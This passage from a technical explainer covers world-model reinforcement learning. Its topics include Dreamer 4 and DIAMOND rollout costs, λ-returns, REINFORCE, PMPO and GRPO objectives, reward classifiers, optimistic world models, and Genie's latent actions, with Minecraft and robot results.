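| Oasis (small) | 1.6 s | 20 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | 1.6 s | about 5 (estimate) | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 s | 21 | 14 of 16 |

Dreamer 4 is fast enough for live play in Minecraft, which runs at 20 frames per second. The large Oasis model managed tasks such as placing torches and opening a door. But when the player began a wall, the model soon generated large structures that nobody had built. These did not follow from the player's actions, even if the video may look plausible.

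The test is small, and Hafner and colleagues chose the tasks, but the gap between 14 and 5 is large. Dreamer 4 still makes mistakes with the inventory, where items can be unclear or change over time. Its 9.6-second memory is also short for a game in which a person takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond. A recurrent model has no fixed memory cutoff, though its hidden state may still lose earlier information.

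### What an imagined step costs

A recurrent model like DreamerV3 needs only one pass per imagined step. STORM, a variant of DreamerV3, replaces the recurrent network with a transformer but keeps a single code per frame. The table gives approximate training times for one Atari game, as listed by Lim and colleagues.

| Agent | Dynamics | Passes per frame | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Recurrent | 1 | 12 hours (V100) |
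| STORM | Transformer, one code per frame | 1 | 9.3 hours (V100), 7 hours (A100) |
| IRIS | Transformer, token by token | 16 | 168 hours (A100) |
| DIAMOND | Diffusion on pixels | 3 | 98 hours (A100) |

STORM's speed shows that transformers aren't inherently slow. IRIS is slow largely because it generates 16 tokens one after another for each frame. Passes also differ in size, so counting them gives only a rough estimate of the compute required.

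Alonso and colleagues timed DIAMOND's training on an RTX 4090. Each imagined step, for a batch of 32 rollouts, takes 20.4 milliseconds: 12.7 to denoise the frame, 7.0 to predict the reward and whether the game ends, and 0.7 for the policy to choose an action. Each policy update uses 15 of these steps, which take up 90% of the update's time. Dreamer 4 takes about 47 milliseconds per frame on a faster GPU, but its network is far larger and its frames are much more detailed.

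### Denoising several frames in parallel

Diffusion rollouts are slow partly because the policy normally waits for a finished frame before it acts, and the model can't start the next frame without that action. In *Horizon Imagination* (Cohen, Nabati et al., ICLR 2026), the model starts denoising later frames while earlier ones are still noisy, and the policy chooses provisional actions from the noisy frames.

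A schedule sets the signal level of frame *t* after *b* passes:

κ(t, b) = −t/ν + (b/B)(1 + (h − 1)/ν), cut off below 0 and above 1

Here *h* is the number of frames, counted from *t* = 0, *B* is the total number of passes, and *ν* sets how many frames the model works on at once. With *h* = 32, *B* = 16 and *ν* = 4, the first three frames are at 0.55, 0.30 and 0.05 after one pass. After two passes, the first frame is finished and the next four are at 0.84, 0.59, 0.34 and 0.09. The model completes all 32 frames in 16 passes, an average of half a pass per frame.

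The policy revises its provisional actions before every pass. If it gives left and right equal probability and the program draws a fresh action each time, the action changes about half the time, and the later frames have to change with it. Cohen and colleagues instead draw the random numbers once and keep them. With two actions and a stored number of 0.55, the player goes left whenever the probability of left is above 0.55. The action changes only if that probability crosses 0.55, and left still occurs with the correct frequency overall. With more actions, the program goes through them in a fixed random order and applies the same kind of test to each.

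In simulations with ten actions and 16 passes, this changed the action at most once on average, while fresh draws changed it in more than half of the passes. With fresh draws, the agent's scores dropped substantially, and collapsed in *Boxing* and *Gopher*. Because the policy has to act on noisy frames in imagined rollouts, it trains on every noise level.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on four Atari games and four games in Craftium, a 3D environment similar to Minecraft. The agent did about as well when the model generated 32 frames in 16 passes as when it generated them in order, one per pass. Halving the passes cut training time on Atari by less than half, from about 27 hours to 19, because the other parts of training took as long as before. The method currently works only for discrete actions. The comparison also doesn't show that 16 passes for 32 frames can match DIAMOND, which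 uses three passes per frame. On the same four Atari games, Lim and colleagues report better overall results for JEDI, which generates its frames in order.

Another reason Horizon Imagination trains faster than DIAMOND, which takes 98 hours, is that it generates fewer imagined frames. By the published settings, it generates about 22 million per game, compared with DIAMOND's 190 million or so. DIAMOND's small network is still faster per frame. Its timings work out at about 2,500 frames per second, while Horizon Imagination's much larger network produces about 1,470 on an RTX 4090 with 16 passes.

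## How a policy is trained on imagined rollouts

Ha and Schmidhuber's evolutionary search works for a controller with about a thousand parameters. To train larger policies, the Dreamer agents estimate how good each action was and adjust the weights by gradient descent. They use two networks, the actor (the policy) and the critic (the value function).

### One training update

A Dreamer agent alternates between acting in the real environment, training the world model on the recordings, and training the actor and critic inside the model. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, describe the last of these for DreamerV2. One update goes as follows:

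1. Draw 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps each, and run the world model over them to get a latent state for every step.
2. From each of these 2,500 states, let the actor choose an action and the dynamics model predict the next state. Repeat for 15 steps, without decoding any images.
3. Predict a reward for each imagined step and the probability that the episode continues, and let the critic estimate the value of each state.
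4. Work backwards from the end of each rollout to compute a return for every state.
5. Move the critic's estimates towards these returns.
6. Change the actor so that actions with better returns become more likely.

One update therefore turns 2,500 recorded steps into 37,500 imagined ones. The world model's weights stay fixed from step 2 onwards, because otherwise the actor's objective could raise the predicted return just by making the reward predictor predict higher rewards. The actor needs no memory of its own, because the latent state already summarises the past.

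### Why rollouts start from recorded states

A rollout that starts from a recorded state can cover a late situation in a game without predicting everything that leads up to it, which avoids the errors that would build up along the way. In Minecraft, a player needs about 24,000 actions to get a diamond, but a 15-step rollout can start beside one if any recording contains that moment. However, a rollout can't start from a situation that isn't in the recordings.

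The choice of starting states also matters. Dreamer 4 starts only one rollout from each recorded context, which makes the starting points more varied and saves memory. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains robot policies and starts some rollouts shortly before the point where the policy typically fails. When every rollout started at the beginning of the task instead, average success on two sets of simulated tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

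### The critic and the λ-return

Suppose a fireball will hit the player in 35 steps. A 15-step rollout ends with the player alive whatever the actor does, so its rewards give the actor no incentive to move. The critic can provide that incentive by assigning a low value to a final state in which the player is still in the fireball's path.

DreamerV3 depends heavily on its critic because its imagined rollouts are short. The DreamerV3 paper gives the prediction horizon as 16 in the text and 15 in the list of settings, presumably because 15 steps connect 16 states. With the paper's discount factor of 0.997, if every step earned a reward of 1, the first 16 rewards would make up less than 5% of the return, and the critic would have to estimate the rest. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) found that the first Dreamer agent's performance depended much less on rollout length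 when it had a critic.

The agents combine predicted rewards and values in the λ-return:

R_t = r_t + γ c_t [ (1 − λ) v_{t+1} + λ R_{t+1} ]

Here *r_t* is the reward that follows action *a_t*, *v_{t+1}* is the critic's value for the next state, and *c_t* is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise. At the last state, the return is the critic's value.

Take a rollout with three states and two actions, where γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The rewards are 0 and 1, and the values are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. Working backwards:

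R_3 = 1.0

R_2 = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0) = 1.9

R_1 = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.9) = 1.215

The first return is a weighted average of two estimates. One uses a single reward and then the critic, which gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The other uses both rewards and then the critic, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1.0 = 1.71. A larger λ shifts weight from the critic's nearby estimates to the predicted rewards. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 set λ to 0.95, so in a 15-step rollout, the estimate that uses all 15 rewards gets about half the weight in the first state's return.

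The DreamerV2 paper uses the next state's value, *v_{t+1}*, in the formula, as above, while the DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 papers print *v_t*. With the example's numbering, using *v_t* would give 1.04 and 1.81. The two versions can be reconciled if *r_t* and *v_t* both belong to the state that the action leads to, but anyone implementing the formula has to check which state each symbol refers to.

The first two Dreamer agents train the critic with a squared error:

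L_critic = ½ Σ_t ( v(s_t) − sg(R_t) )²

DreamerV3 predicts a distribution over returns, using the same kind of bins as its reward predictor, and minimises −ln *p(R_t | s_t)*.

In both cases the target contains the critic's own estimates, so an overestimate at one state can spread to the states before it. DreamerV2 computes its targets with a copy of the critic that it updates only every 100 gradient steps. DreamerV3 instead keeps the critic close to a moving average of its earlier versions. It also trains the critic on recorded rewards, with a weight of 0.3, which helps in environments where rewards are hard to predict.

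### Passing gradients back through the model

The first Dreamer agent improves its actor by differentiating the whole rollout. It first writes the random choice of action as a calculation:

a_t = tanh( μ(s_t) + σ(s_t) ε ), where ε comes from a standard Gaussian

The noise ε is drawn separately, so the action changes smoothly with the actor's weights φ. The actor maximises

J(φ) = E[ Σ_t R_t ]

by following the gradient through the predicted rewards, values and states. For one action and the reward it leads to, the chain rule gives

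∂r/∂φ = (∂r/∂s′) (∂s′/∂a) (∂a/∂φ)

where *s′* is the next state. The middle factor comes from the dynamics model. In a driving game, it gives the direction in which a little more steering would move the car. Schmidhuber's 1990 controller used a model's derivatives in the same way.

This gives a precise signal from few samples. Across 20 simulated control tasks, the agent averaged 823 after 5 million real steps, compared with 332 for PlaNet. The model-free D4PG averaged 786 after 100 million steps. The agent and PlaNet used the same type of world model, so most of the gap between them probably comes from replacing PlaNet's short-range planner with an actor and critic.

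The method needs a differentiable model with accurate derivatives, but the model is trained only to match its predictions to recordings. A model can predict the next state well and still be wrong about how that state would change with a slightly different action. Each step also multiplies the gradient by a factor of ∂s_{t+1}/∂s_t. If that factor were always 1.5, the gradient would grow more than 400-fold over 15 steps, and if it were 0.5, it would almost vanish.

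DreamerV2 has to use straight-through gradients for discrete actions and codes, and these bias the gradient estimate. Hafner and colleagues found that passing gradients through the model still worked substantially better than the alternative, REINFORCE, on continuous control, but substantially worse on Atari.

### REINFORCE with normalised returns

REINFORCE makes an action more likely if its return turned out better than expected, without differentiating the model. DreamerV3 uses it for both discrete and continuous actions:

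L_actor = −Σ_t [ sg( (R_t − v_t) / max(1, S) ) ln π(a_t | s_t) + η H(π(· | s_t)) ]

The difference *R_t* − *v_t* is called the advantage. In the worked example, the advantages are 1.215 − 0.5 = 0.715 and 1.9 − 0.8 = 1.1, so the update makes both actions more likely. Subtracting *v_t* reduces the noise in the gradient. It doesn't change the gradient's average, because *v_t* doesn't depend on the action. The last term rewards entropy, with η = 0.0003, so that the actor keeps trying different actions.

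A fixed entropy weight η works across tasks only if their returns have a similar scale. DreamerV3 therefore divides the advantages by *S*, a moving average of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. Using percentiles prevents a few rollouts with unusually high returns from setting the scale. If *S* is 800, an advantage of 80 becomes 0.1. The divisor never drops below 1, because when rewards are rare, the returns may differ only through small errors in the critic. Dividing by such a small spread would amplify those errors until they outweighed the entropy term and the agent stopped exploring.

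REINFORCE needs the model to produce realistic states, rewards and values, but unlike backpropagation through the model, it doesn't need their derivatives to be accurate. However, its gradient estimates have high variance. If the actor steps left and a monster happens not to shoot, the step gets credit for the luck. Averaging over many rollouts reduces this noise, which is easier when thousands of them run in parallel inside a small latent model.

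### PMPO: using only the sign of the advantage

Dreamer 4 trains a policy for 20 Minecraft tasks from fixed recordings. It first trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, which is called behaviour cloning. It then keeps a frozen copy of this policy as a reference, π_prior, and improves the original on imagined rollouts. This second step changes only the small policy and value networks on top of the transformer, which stays frozen.

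The training objective is called PMPO. It puts imagined steps with an advantage of zero or more in a set *D⁺* and the rest in *D⁻*, and minimises

L = (1 − α)/|D⁻| · Σ_{D⁻} ln π(a_i | s_i) − α/|D⁺| · Σ_{D⁺} ln π(a_i | s_i) + (β/N) Σ_i KL( π(· | s_i) ‖ π_prior(· | s_i) )

The first term makes bad actions less likely, the second makes good ones more likely, and the third penalises moving away from the recorded behaviour. Hafner and colleagues set α to 0.5 and β to 0.3. Tasks with large returns get no more weight than tasks with small ones, so the objective needs no normalisation. The good and bad sets each get half the weight, whatever their size. If 990 steps are good and 10 are bad, each bad step counts 99 times as much as a good one.

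Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) introduced PMPO in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* and explained why training on bad examples needs the penalty. Training can lower a bad action's log probability without limit, and the example doesn't show which action should replace it. The penalty preserves the rest of the reference policy while training removes the bad action. They found that training on good examples alone doesn't need the penalty.

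Dreamer 4 reverses the direction of their penalty. Suppose the recorded players dig 49.5% of the time in some situation, walk 49.5% of the time and jump 1% of the time. The two versions penalise new policies as follows:

| New policy | Original: KL(π_prior ‖ π) | Dreamer 4: KL(π ‖ π_prior) |
|---|---|---|
| 98% dig, 1% walk, 1% jump | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| 10% dig, 10% walk, 80% jump | 1.54 | 3.19 |

The original version penalises a policy about equally for settling on one common action and for adopting a rare one. Dreamer 4's version penalises the first change lightly and the second heavily. This suits a world model trained on fixed recordings, which contain few examples of what rare actions do.

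Imagined training improved on the cloned policy. Across 1,000 episodes in the real game, the success rate for making an iron pickaxe rose from 16.9% to 29.0%, and the average time for successful episodes fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The success rate for collecting a log was already 99.6% with the cloned policy and did not improve. The comparison measures the effect of imagined training as a whole and doesn't test PMPO against REINFORCE.

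PMPO works poorly when the size of an advantage matters, because it counts an action that gains 0.001 as much as one that gains 100. If no reward occurs in a rollout, the advantages may consist entirely of small critic errors, but their signs still determine which actions become more likely. The penalty limits this damage, but it also makes it harder to discover a good strategy that the recorded players rarely used.

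### GRPO: comparing rollouts from the same start

Vision-language-action (VLA) policies are large networks that map camera images and a written instruction to a robot's movements. For these, several groups use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method known from training language models. It has no critic. In Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *WMPO*, the policy and a video world model generate a group of *G* complete attempts from the same starting frames, and a classifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The advantage of attempt *i* is

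A_i = ( R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G) ) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

If two out of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The policy then maximises the average over all attempts and steps of

min( ρ A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ), where ρ = π(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

The ratio ρ is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the rollout was generated. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of an action from a successful attempt stops improving the training objective once ρ reaches 1.2. This limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the policy.

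GRPO suits a learned world model because the model can restart from the same frames as often as needed. With a physical robot, someone would have to put every object back in place before each attempt. But the model has to stay accurate until the task ends, because GRPO has no critic to estimate the rewards that would follow a short rollout. Zhu and colleagues generate video instead of latent states so that the policy can use what it learned from real images, but this takes more computation. The world model in *WoVR* generates 23 frames per second, so a 512-frame attempt takes about 22 seconds.

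Another weakness is that every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the robot drops a banana, picks it up again and succeeds, the update also makes the drop more likely. Jiang and colleagues count only the steps up to the first success and divide each attempt's contribution to the update by the number of those steps, which gives each action in a short attempt more weight. When all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Zhu and colleagues discard such groups and generate new ones.

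They also leave out the penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which saves memory and lets the robot find new behaviour. Dreamer 4 keeps this penalty. Without the penalty, training relies more on the world model and the success classifier being accurate for actions that are rare in the recordings.

### Where the reward comes from

A model trained only on video can predict that a gripper will close around a banana, but it has no output that counts this as success. One solution is to add a reward head, like DreamerV3's reward predictor. The Minecraft recordings come with a log of events such as mining a block, which Hafner and colleagues converted into rewards for the 20 tasks. They then trained the policy and reward heads together:

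L = −Σ_{n=0}^{8} ln p(a_{t+n} | h_t) − Σ_{n=0}^{8} ln p(r_{t+n} | h_t)

Here *h_t* is the transformer's output at an extra token that receives the task. Each head predicts the current step and the next eight. The parts of the transformer that predict the video can't attend to the task token. If they could, the model might learn that a diamond tends to appear when the task is to mine one, whatever the player does. The video loss excludes the half of the training sequences that show a task being completed, because they would make the model predict success too often.

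A separate success classifier can judge the generated video instead. Zhu and colleagues train theirs on eight-frame clips from real attempts. The final clip of a successful attempt is a positive example, and earlier clips and clips from failures are negative ones. The classifier then scores overlapping clips from an imagined video and counts the video as a success if any score is above a threshold. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed successes and false alarms, was above 0.95 on every task. However, a long video gives the classifier many chances for a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% per clip and errors were independent, a failed attempt with 300 clips would pass as a success 26% of the time. Overlapping clips tend to share their errors, so the real figure would be lower.

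A vision-language model can be used to reward partial progress. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the openly available Qwen3-VL to read four frames and the task description and rate progress from 0 to 10. They generated the labels automatically, with 0 for every frame of a failed attempt, 10 for success, and values in between that rise as a successful attempt nears its end. These labels measure time more than progress. The label keeps rising even if the robot pauses halfway through a successful attempt, and an attempt that almost succeeds is labeled 0 throughout. With this model, the policy learned faster at first than with a simple classifier that judges single frames, but it reached similar final performance, and rollouts took about three times as long. Jiang and colleagues used the classifier for their main experiments.

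### Wrong rewards and wrong dynamics

Errors in the reward model and in the dynamics can both make a bad action look good, but they have different causes and remedies. Suppose a robot has to put a banana on a plate. If the imagined video correctly shows the banana beside the plate and the classifier labels this a success, the reward model is wrong. The policy will learn to put the banana beside the plate, and it will do so reliably on the real robot. A person can spot the mistake by watching the imagined video, and relabeling existing recordings may be enough to fix it.

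If the imagined gripper lifts a banana that the real one would let slip, the world model's dynamics are wrong. Even a perfect classifier will label the rollout a success, because the video shows one. Jiang and colleagues give an example of this kind, a grasp that succeeds in the model's prediction but fails on the real robot. The error may not be visible in the imagined video, and relabelling can't correct it. The model usually needs new recordings of what the policy's actions do.

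Errors in predicted rewards and predicted states also spread differently. A wrong reward leaves the predicted states unchanged, although a critic can carry the error back to its value estimates for earlier states. A wrong state becomes the input to the next prediction, so everything after it may be wrong, including the rewards. Replaying the imagined actions in the real environment from the same starting point can show which kind of error occurred. If the real video matches the imagined one but the task has failed, the reward model is at fault. If the videos diverge, the dynamics model is at fault.

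## Where the training data comes from: own experience, fixed recordings and unlabelled video

A world model is reliable only for situations and actions close to those in its training data. Hafner and colleagues saw this when they trained Dreamer 4 only on recordings from the Overworld, the part of Minecraft with forests, deserts and oceans. The model made poor predictions when they started it from frames of the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks. The data must cover actions as well as situations. If no recorded player ever walks into lava, the model can't learn from the recordings what happens to one who does, even if lava often appears on screen.

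An agent that can act in the real environment can collect the data its model lacks. Recordings of skilled people let it learn without collecting data itself, and they contain situations that a beginner would take a long time to reach. Ordinary video is far more plentiful than either, but it doesn't record actions, such as which button a player pressed.

### Learning from the agent's own experience

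The first three Dreamer agents alternate between real play and training, so each round adds data from the latest policy. If the policy has learned a movement that makes imagined fireballs disappear, real fireballs will hit the player in the next round, and refitting the model on this data reduces the error.

This loop doesn't correct errors about actions that the policy avoids. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, trace the problem to a 1979 result in control theory. Suppose an agent always fits the most likely model to its data and then follows the best policy for that model. When this process settles, the model is sure to be right only about the actions that the policy takes:

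p_∞(s′ | s, π_∞(s)) = p*(s′ | s, π_∞(s))

Here p* is the true dynamics, and p_∞ and π_∞ are the final model and policy. With J(p, π) as the expected return of policy π under dynamics p, and π* as the truly best policy, it follows that

J(p_∞, π_∞) = J(p*, π_∞) ≤ J(p*, π*)

The model predicts the final policy's return correctly, so nothing the agent experiences contradicts the model, even if a much better policy exists. This happened to Sutton's agents, which kept taking the long route after he had opened a shortcut.

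An agent can play two slot machines. Machine A pays one coin half of the time. Machine B pays one coin 80% of the time, but it paid only once in the agent's first five plays. The payout rate that best fits those five plays is 20%, so the agent plays only A from then on. Its estimate for A becomes more accurate, but its estimate for B stays at 20%.

### Curiosity and disagreement

DreamerV3 keeps its actions somewhat random, so it would try machine B now and then. Mete and colleagues point out that this is often not enough when rewards are rare. If a reward requires ten particular actions in a row, with four choices at each step, random play finds it about once in a million attempts.

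Simulus addresses this with a curiosity bonus for situations where several predictions disagree. Ramanan Sekar and colleagues had already trained a policy to seek disagreement in imagined rollouts in 2020, with an agent called Plan2Explore. They gave a Dreamer-style world model a group of K small networks, each of which predicts the next frame's embedding from the current state and action. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

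b(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) · Σ_k ‖ μ_k(s, a) − μ̄(s, a) ‖²

Here μ_k is the prediction of network *k* and μ̄ is the average prediction. The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of training data and to differ where there is little.

Many earlier curiosity methods computed the exploration bonus only after the agent had reached a new state, by which time the state was less novel. Plan2Explore computes the bonus for imagined states, so the policy can learn to head for places the agent has never visited. It explores without any task reward. Afterwards, a researcher supplies a reward function, and the agent trains a policy for that task in the model it has already learned. On simulated control tasks, the results came close to those of a Dreamer agent that had received the reward from the start.

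However, the bonus rewards the agent equally for filling any gap in the model, whether or not that gap matters for the task. In a world as large as Minecraft's, the agent could use its whole budget exploring unfamiliar landscapes that contain nothing useful.

### Optimistic world models

Mete and colleagues take a different approach and bias the model itself towards higher rewards. They build on a method from 1982, which chooses the model *p* that maximises

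α(t) max_π J(p, π) + (1/t) Σ_τ ln p(s_{τ+1} | s_τ, a_τ)

The first term favours models in which a good policy would get a high reward, and the second measures how well the model fits the *t* recorded steps. The first term's weight, α(t), has to shrink to zero, but slowly enough that tα(t) grows without limit. For example, α(t) = 1/√t meets both conditions.

Suppose the agent knows that machine B pays out either 20% or 80% of the time, and its plays of B so far have given one win and four losses. These results are 64 times as likely at 20% as at 80%, a gap of about 4.2 in log-likelihood, and the gap stays the same for as long as the agent plays only A. But if B paid out 80% of the time, the best available average payout per play would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The agent credits the 80% estimate with this gain of 0.3 multiplied by √t, where t is the number of plays. The credit passes 4.2 after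 about 190 plays, and the agent then tries B again. A few more losses will restore the low estimate if B really pays out 20% of the time, and otherwise the agent has stopped wrongly avoiding B.

Searching over all possible models isn't practical for a neural network, so Mete and colleagues add a loss term to the usual training. In their version of DreamerV3 it is

L_opt = −α(t) Σ_t A_t ln p(z_{t+1} | h_{t+1}) − η Σ_t H( p(z_{t+1} | h_{t+1}) )

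where A_t is the advantage and H is entropy. This is DreamerV3's actor loss with the probability of the next code in place of the probability of an action. When an imagined step turns out better than the critic expected, training makes the outcome that the model drew at that step more likely.

DreamerV3 normally keeps the world model fixed during imagined practice, but the optimistic version lets predicted returns change the model. If the model predicts too few fireballs, the agent will enter rooms it would otherwise avoid, and training on what happens there will correct the model. This only works if the agent keeps playing the real game. Fixed recordings provide no new data to correct the optimism, so offline methods usually need to be pessimistic about actions that the data barely covers.

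Optimistic DreamerV3 averaged 1.53 on Atari 100K, where 1 is human level, compared with 0.97 for the ordinary version. In a longer test of 40 million samples on *Private Eye*, a game with very rare rewards, it earned nearly twice as much as the ordinary version. It also did better on *Enduro* and *UpNDown*, where rewards are frequent and exploration should matter less. The entropy term may contribute to those gains by making the imagined rollouts more varied.

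### Minecraft diamonds from the agent's own play

Getting a diamond in Minecraft is a difficult exploration problem because a player first has to obtain a series of 11 other items, each needed for a later one. Hafner and colleagues applied DreamerV3 to this task with its default settings, no human recordings and no designed curriculum. Every episode took place in a new random world. Each agent had 100 million steps in the real game, or about 1,400 hours of play at 20 steps per second, and training took nine days on one GPU.

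Every DreamerV3 agent in the experiments found a diamond. Several strong model-free agents got as far as an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, but none found a diamond. DreamerV3 had no disagreement bonus, but the rewards for intermediate items probably made up for this, because the agent only had to discover the next item, not the whole sequence at once.

The result measures whether an agent ever found a diamond, not how often it did. An episode lasts at most 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes, so 100 million steps contain at least 2,700 episodes, and a diamond in any one counts. The game was easier to control than the version people play. Hafner and colleagues changed the rule for breaking blocks because a policy that samples a new action at every step has trouble holding a key down long enough. The agent could also craft an item with a single command instead of using the game's menus.

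### Minecraft diamonds from fixed recordings

For a physical robot, 1,400 hours of practice by a half-trained policy could be slow, expensive and dangerous. Dreamer 4 instead learned offline, without playing the real Minecraft during training. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of gameplay that OpenAI had paid people to record for an earlier agent, VPT (Video PreTraining). The recordings include mouse and keyboard actions and a log of game events.

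The test consisted of 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. The agent received only pixels and had to use the mouse and keyboard for everything, including crafting in the game's menus. However, it had help with planning from a fixed sequence of instructions for which item to obtain next.

Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of the episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It obtained a diamond in 0.7%, or seven episodes. With so few successes, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 1.4%.

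Hafner and colleagues compared it with several agents trained only by behaviour cloning:

| Agent | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VPT | Imitates 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, with actions estimated by a network, then a selection of early-game videos | Makes sticks in 53% of episodes and rarely gets further |
| Behaviour cloning from scratch | Imitates relevant parts of the 2,541 hours | Better than VPT |
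| Gemma 3 agent | The same, starting from Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model | Iron pickaxe in 11% |
| Dreamer 4 before imagined training | The same, starting from the world model | Iron pickaxe in 16.9% |
| Dreamer 4 | Imagined training added | Iron pickaxe in 29.0%, diamond in 0.7% |

VPT did poorly even though it had about 100 times as much video as Dreamer 4. Its action labels were estimates, and unlike Dreamer 4, it received no instructions about what to do next, so the comparison doesn't show which disadvantage mattered more.

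The bottom three rows show more clearly how the world model helped. Starting imitation from the world model instead of Gemma 3 raised the iron pickaxe rate by about 6 percentage points, even though Gemma 3 had been trained with much more data and compute. Learning to predict Minecraft video therefore seems to produce features that are also useful for choosing actions. Imagined training then added another 12 points.

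Behaviour cloning copies the players' detours and mistakes along with their good decisions. Imagined training can favour the actions that lead to the item, which is consistent with successful episodes taking less time afterwards. The improvement was larger for items that come later in the sequence, possibly because small gains at each stage multiply. For example, raising an agent's chance of passing each of ten stages from 90% to 95% raises its chance of completing all ten from 35% to 60%.

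Dreamer 4's 0.7% is the share of one-hour attempts that found a diamond, whereas DreamerV3's perfect record counts any run that found at least one. At a 0.7% success rate, 1,400 independent one-hour attempts would almost certainly produce at least one diamond, so Dreamer 4 would also succeed by DreamerV3's measure. Dreamer 4 had a harder control problem, although it could learn from people who already knew how to play. Its training runs also used much more hardware, between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU chips.

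### Latent actions in the first Genie

Most video has no record of actions. VPT trained a network on the paid players' recordings to infer the action from the surrounding frames, then used it to label YouTube videos. This method still requires labelled recordings from the same game.

The first Genie, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, needed no action labels. It learned from 30,000 hours of internet videos of 2D platform games. Its latent actions are codes for what changes from one frame to the next, and it learns them as follows:

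1. An encoder receives the frames so far, *o_1* to *o_t*, and also the next frame, *o_{t+1}*. It outputs a vector.
2. The program replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a codebook of only eight entries. This entry is the latent action *ã_t*.
3. A decoder receives the earlier frames and *ã_t*, but not the next frame, and has to reconstruct the next frame.
4. Training reduces the reconstruction error, along with the usual codebook losses.
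5. A separate dynamics model learns to predict the next frame's tokens from the earlier tokens and the latent actions.
6. When someone plays, the encoder is no longer necessary. The player picks one of the eight codes for each frame, and the dynamics model generates the result.

The codebook has to be small because, with a large enough code, the encoder could pass the whole next frame to the decoder, making the reconstruction perfect and the "action" meaningless. Eight entries can carry at most three bits. Since the decoder already has the earlier frames, those bits are most useful for information missing from those frames, which in a platform game is mainly what the player did. People could try the eight codes and find that one moved the character right and another made it jump. Each code usually had the same effect in different games.

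However, the code may also capture other events that earlier frames don't determine. If a monster shoots at random, the code might come to represent whether a fireball appears. An agent trained in such a model could then avoid fireballs by choosing the code for "no fireball", even though no button in the real game stops the monster from shooting.

The codes also have to be mapped to real buttons before a policy can use them outside the model. Genie's developers tested this with *CoinRun*, a platform game. They used the encoder to label videos of an expert with latent actions, trained a policy to predict these, and then used a small set of labelled play to translate the codes into buttons. With only 200 labelled examples, the policy performed as well as one trained on the true actions. However, it learned by imitating an expert rather than by practising in Genie's generated games. Genie generated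 about one frame per second, which was too slow for much practice.

### How many action labels Dreamer 4 needs

Dreamer 4 can learn from a large amount of unlabelled video combined with a small amount of video labelled with the player's actions. Where the actions are missing, the model receives a learned placeholder and has to allow for everything the player might do next, such as turning left, turning right or standing still. It then needs the labelled video only to learn which of these possibilities goes with which input.

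Hafner and colleagues tested how many labels this takes. They trained models on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only some of it. Each model received 320 frames of an unfamiliar recording and predicted the next 16 from the player's actions. Hafner and colleagues compared the predictions with the real frames using PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, and SSIM, which compares local patterns in the image. They then placed each score on a scale from a model with no action labels to a model with all of them:

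(score − score without actions) / (score with all actions − score without actions)

| Actions supplied | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours (0.4%) | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours (4%) | 85% | 100% |
| Overworld only, tested in the Nether and the End | 76% | 80% |

With 10 hours of labels, the model achieved over half of the possible improvement on both measures. The result is more impressive because the labels came from the first recordings in the dataset rather than a random sample, so they covered fewer players and worlds.

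The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which the model trained on video from all three of Minecraft's dimensions but received actions only for the Overworld. The End, with its yellow blocks and black towers, looks as different from the Overworld as the Nether does. The model still predicted the effects of the player's actions fairly well in both the Nether and the End. The model without any Nether video had made poor predictions there, so this one apparently learned what the two dimensions are like from the unlabelled video and what the controls do from the Overworld labels.

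Hafner and colleagues conclude that world models could eventually learn mostly from web videos. Their results support this across different parts of one game, where the same key always moves the same kind of body. Learning about a robot's gripper from videos of human hands would be a much bigger step. The test also covers only 0.8 seconds of prediction, and image scores averaged over ordinary play may reveal little about rare actions such as getting into a boat. They did not train a policy in the models that had few labels. Such a policy would also need a reward, which for the diamond test came from the event log. Web videos have no such log.

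### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

The later Genie models generate 3D worlds. Google DeepMind (2024) suggested when presenting Genie 2 that future agents could train in an unlimited supply of new worlds. Genie 3 followed in 2025. Hafner and colleagues could not include it in their comparison of Minecraft models because it accepted only camera movements and a single "interact" button. Waymo later built a driving simulator, the Waymo World Model, on Genie 3.

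SIMA 2 is Google DeepMind's Gemini-based agent that follows instructions in 3D games. According to Google DeepMind (2025), during training Gemini sets a task and estimates a reward for the agent's attempt, and later versions of the agent learn from the stored attempts. The company has run this cycle in newly generated Genie worlds as well as in existing games.

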